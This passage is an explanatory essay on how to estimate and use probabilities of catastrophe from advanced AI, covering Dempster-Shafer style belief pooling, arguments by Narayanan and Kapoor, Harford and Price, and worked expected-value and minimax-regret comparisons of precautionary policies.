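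Measuring ignorance separately can also help explain disagreements. Lohn shows that the sceptics and the concerned group in the 2023 study of AI risk, whose probabilities differed by a factor of 250, could in principle have had the same Belief in catastrophe. They would then have disagreed only about the evidence against it and how much they didn't know. Their arguments suggest their Beliefs differed too, but nobody asked them the questions that would have settled this.

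### Combining opinions

The method's biggest problem, which Lohn acknowledges, is that different ways of combining people's assessments can give very different answers. Dempster's rule and Yager's rule are for independent evidence. Both multiply two people's assessments together, which leaves some conflict where one person's evidence contradicts the other's. Dempster's rule removes the conflict and scales up what remains, while Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance. Logarithmic pooling is for people who interpret the same evidence differently, and it works roughly like an average.

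| | Two optimists, each [0.95, 0.05, 0] | An optimist [0.95, 0.05, 0] and a pessimist [0.05, 0.95, 0] |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | [0.997, 0.003, 0] | [0.5, 0.5, 0] |
| Yager's rule | [0.9025, 0.0025, 0.095] | [0.0475, 0.0475, 0.905] |
| Logarithmic pooling | [0.95, 0.05, 0] | [0.5, 0.5, 0] |

Two optimists who agree completely can therefore produce a combined Belief in benefit of 99.7, 90 or 95 percent, depending on the rule. The highest figure would be right only if they had based their views on separate evidence. For the optimist and the pessimist, Dempster's rule treats the future of civilisation like the toss of a coin known to be fair, while Yager's rule leaves us almost completely ignorant. Yager's answer seems better here, but oddly, when two people agree, the same rule makes them less confident together than either is alone.

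Dempster's rule can also produce absurd results. In an example modelled on one by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one expert gives 99 percent to flourishing and 1 percent to stagnation, while another gives 99 percent to extinction and 1 percent to stagnation. Stagnation is the only outcome both consider possible, so the rule assigns it 100 percent, although each expert gave it only 1 percent.

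Lohn accepts that people who state a Belief are still trying "to quantify the unknowable", and may be less accurate than when they state probabilities, because they have had less practice. Beliefs are also harder to check. We can test a set of probabilities for calibration, but a Belief of 0.19 doesn't imply that anything happens 19 percent of the time.

Lohn advises policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. These are good questions to ask an optimist about AI, and the answers would be useful even if nobody combined them with a formula.

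### Should these probabilities inform policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not rely on these probabilities. They don't mind if researchers and companies make forecasts, but they think a government that restricts people's freedom, for example by stopping developers from releasing AI models openly, owes those people an explanation they could reasonably accept. They see only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and think all three fail for the risk of human extinction from AI.

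The inductive method uses past cases. It works for car insurance, where choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by only 20 percent. But in their view, extinct animals and the industrial revolution are no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

The deductive way to estimate a probability is to use a reliable model. Scientists can estimate the risk from giant asteroids, although none has struck in recorded history, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency falls as size increases. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to ruin the world's harvests. There is no comparable model of how technology and governments will develop.

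That leaves subjective probabilities, which rest on the forecaster's judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a good track record, which might make up for the lack of an explanation, can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, one of whom reports it exactly while the other never says less than 1 percent. It would take about 100 million forecasts under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score, to be 95 percent sure that the first would score better.

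This objection matters most to people arguing over whether the risk of extinction is 1 percent or 1 in a million. The optimist's 5 percent chance of a bad outcome is large enough that a much shorter record can show whether someone's 95 percent forecasts usually come true.

Narayanan and Kapoor focus their criticism on high estimates of risk because people use those estimates to argue for restrictions. They say low estimates would need the same scrutiny if anyone used them to justify limits on freedom. By the same reasoning, if a government wanted to give AI companies public money or protect them from lawsuits on the grounds that AI is 95 percent likely to be beneficial, taxpayers and people harmed by AI could demand a justification for that number.

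A product manager at Metaculus, writing in a personal capacity, replied that the alternative to numbers is vague language. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves discuss policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible", a word that readers may understand very differently. Numbers can also be useful for events with few precedents. On 15 December 2021, Metaculus forecasters gave a 34 percent chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. Their forecast had risen to 45 percent by late January and 70 percent by 11 February, when some commentators were still confident that Russia would not invade. Russia invaded on 24 February. However, those forecasters could follow news of troop movements and learned the answer within weeks.

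An example in the same reply unintentionally shows how numbers can expose inconsistent beliefs. A hypothetical person puts the risk of extinction from AI at 1 in a million, but would raise that estimate to 1 in 1,000 if an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The person gives such an attack a 1 percent chance. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1 percent chance of reaching 1 in 1,000 already implies a risk of at least 1 in 100,000, ten times the stated estimate. The mistake could not have been found if the person had only called the risk "tiny" and the attack "worrying".

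A reader's comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raises a stronger objection, that uncertainty counts against claims on both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. If nobody can estimate that risk well, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident about what would increase it. They promise to defend their claim about restrictions elsewhere, and they may be able to do so without estimating the total risk, but it needs as much support as the claims they criticise.

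Another comment on the essay points out that a probability of disaster may already include people's efforts to prevent it. If astronomers found an asteroid on course for Earth and we were sure to deflect it, the chance of an impact would be close to zero, but we would still need to deflect it. Similarly, someone may be 95 percent confident that AI will benefit civilisation partly because they expect governments and companies to be careful. If a government relaxed its safety rules because of that estimate, the estimate would be less justified.

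In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) asks what these forecasts are meant to achieve. People often make predictions as small talk, to get attention or to improve their reputation. Even when they want to make better decisions, an accurate number may not help. Harford describes planners at a large maker of mainframe computers who carefully forecast world demand for computing power but gave little thought to whether people would want it in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. Even a perfect forecast would not have told them what to build. Similarly, knowing that AI is 95 percent likely to be beneficial would not tell a government which dangers to prepare for.

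### When the number changes the decision

Suppose we have to choose between building advanced AI and never building it, and we want the best result on average. Let the good outcome be an improvement of size G over a world without AI, and the bad outcome a loss of size B. At 95 percent confidence, the expected value of building it is:

**0.95 × G − 0.05 × B**

At 95 percent confidence in a good outcome, the expected value is positive only if the harm from a bad outcome would be less than 19 times the benefit from a good one. This limit equals the odds of a good outcome, so it is 4 times at 80 percent confidence and 99 times at 99 percent.

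Whether 95 percent is high enough depends on what could go wrong. Many people would refuse a 1 in 20 chance of dying tomorrow in return for double their income and five extra years of life, which suggests that they consider death more than 19 times as bad as those gains are good. But the optimist's 5 percent may consist mostly of mild disappointments. If extinction accounts for only one of the five percentage points, and the other four are futures no better or worse than a world without AI, the expected value is negative only when extinction is more than 95 times as bad as the good outcome is good.

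Governments more often have to decide whether to pay for a precaution, such as stricter testing. Its expected gain is:

**share of the risk removed × risk × (G + B)**

Suppose a precaution removes a fifth of the risk, and the good and bad outcomes are the same size (the stake). Each percentage point of risk removed is worth 2 percent of the stake, because it replaces a loss of the stake with an equal gain. At 95 percent confidence, the precaution cuts the risk from 5 to 4 percent, so it is worth 2 percent of the stake. At 80 percent confidence, it cuts the risk from 20 to 16 percent, so it is worth 8 percent.

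If the precaution means giving up 1 percent of the stake, it is worth taking at either 80 or 95 percent confidence of benefit, so the two sides don't need to settle their argument about probabilities. Only someone more than 97.5 percent confident should refuse it. If it means giving up 5 percent, the threshold falls to 87.5 percent, so the precaution is worth taking at 80 percent confidence but not at 95. A person's confidence then matters, but only in whether it is above or below the threshold. Someone whose range is 60 to 85 percent can decide as easily as someone with an exact credence, because the whole range is below 87.5 percent.

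The size of the bad outcome can matter more than the optimist's confidence. If the bad outcome is 19 times as bad as the good one is good, then at 95 percent confidence the same precaution is worth 20 percent of the good outcome's value. Even the optimist should then be willing to give up 5 percent of the good outcome's value for it.

The decision can also depend on how well the precaution works. If it removes only a twentieth of the risk, and the good and bad outcomes are of equal size, it is worth 0.5 percent of the stake to the optimist, who should not give up 1 percent for it. If it is as likely to increase the risk by a fifth as to reduce it by a fifth, it is worth nothing on average at any level of confidence. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restricting AI development would increase the risk, a high p(doom) is a reason to oppose restrictions. Opponents in this debate might therefore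 make more progress by studying whether particular precautions work than by comparing their probability estimates.

The weight of the evidence matters when it is possible to learn more before deciding. Suppose researchers could run a study before anyone builds advanced AI. Ana, who is 95 percent confident that AI will be beneficial, thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the results would lower her confidence to 30 percent. Otherwise, they would raise it to 98.4 percent. If the possible benefit and harm are equal in size, building AI at 30 percent confidence has an expected loss of 40 percent of the stake, so she would want to stop. Because she sees a 5 percent chance of avoiding that loss, the study is worth 2 percent of the stake to her. Ben is also 95 percent confident, but no result would take him below 50 percent. He would go ahead whatever the study found, so it is worth nothing to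 him for this decision.

### How small a risk can we ignore?

Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, defends a rule of risk management that follows from this kind of calculation: the more disastrous a possible failure, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Price, a philosopher who helped lead two Cambridge University centres that study AI and existential risk, thinks clever people often forget this in public debates. He mainly criticises a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that dismissed talk of existential risk from AI as fearmongering.

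Price compares the dispute with the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals in its booster rockets fail, and the day before the launch they recommended a delay. Under pressure from NASA, their managers overruled them, and all seven crew members died. NASA's management had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its own engineers thought the risk was about 1 in 100.

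For AI, Price suggests a standard at least as strict as that of commercial aviation, which he puts at about one serious accident per 10 million flights. If the 5 percent left over from the optimist's 95 percent confidence were all a risk of extinction, it would be 500,000 times too high. If extinction made up only a hundredth of that 5 percent, the risk would still be 5,000 times too high. By Price's standard, 95 percent confidence in benefit is a reason to take the danger very seriously.

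Price considers the objection that his rule would forbid almost anything, since someone can always claim that a disaster is possible. He answers that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that those probabilities have no sound basis. But a critic can ignore the risk under Price's rule only with good reasons to think it extremely small, and showing that other people's estimates are unreliable doesn't show that the risk is small.

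Price also places the burden of proof on people who want to set the danger aside, because wrongly ignoring a catastrophe would do so much harm, while Narayanan and Kapoor place it on people who want to restrict others' freedom. Both positions are reasonable because they answer different questions. We can use Price's rule to decide which risks deserve attention, but not how much to give up to reduce them, and a government can investigate a danger thoroughly without banning anything. The comparison with aviation also leaves out the harm that caution can do. If advanced AI would cure diseases that kill millions of people a year, a great many people could die if we delayed it until the risk was 1 in 10 million.

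### Policies that work across many estimates

A government that can't settle on a probability can look for policies that do reasonably well across a range of them. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are compatible with many estimates of the risk and helpful even if it is negligible. For instance, protecting hospitals and power grids from cyberattacks would be worthwhile even if AI never threatened civilisation. The reader who objected that uncertainty cuts both ways accepts this aim, but adds that the policies should also help if the risk is high. That requirement is harder to meet, because better cybersecurity might do little against a system more capable than the people defending the network.

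The table compares two made-up precautions with doing nothing, again assuming good and bad outcomes of equal size. The weaker precaution removes a fifth of the risk but gives up 1 percent of the stake, while the stronger one removes half of the risk but gives up 8 percent. The figures are expected gains after subtracting this loss.

| Confidence in benefit | Do nothing | Cheap precaution | Strong precaution |
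|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0 | −0.6% | −7% |
| 95% | 0 | +1% | −3% |
| 80% | 0 | +7% | +12% |
| 50% | 0 | +19% | +42% |

One way to choose is to work out how far each policy could fall short of the best one available, and pick the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest. If the government considers all four levels of confidence reasonable, doing nothing could be up to 42 points worse than the best policy, the cheap precaution 23 and the strong precaution 7, so the government should choose the strong one. If it rules out 50 percent as too gloomy, the largest shortfalls are 12 points for doing nothing, 5 for the cheap precaution and 7 for the strong one, so it should choose the cheap one.

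The government has avoided choosing a single probability, but its decision depends on which probabilities it considers. An optimist and a pessimist could disagree about where the range should end, just as they disagreed about the number. They would still agree that doing nothing is the worst of the three policies, because it has the largest shortfall under either range.

Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to respond faster to new evidence. This favours policies that governments can tighten or relax as they learn more, such as rules about testing and reporting accidents. This approach is harder to apply to a decision to release a system that people may be unable to switch off.
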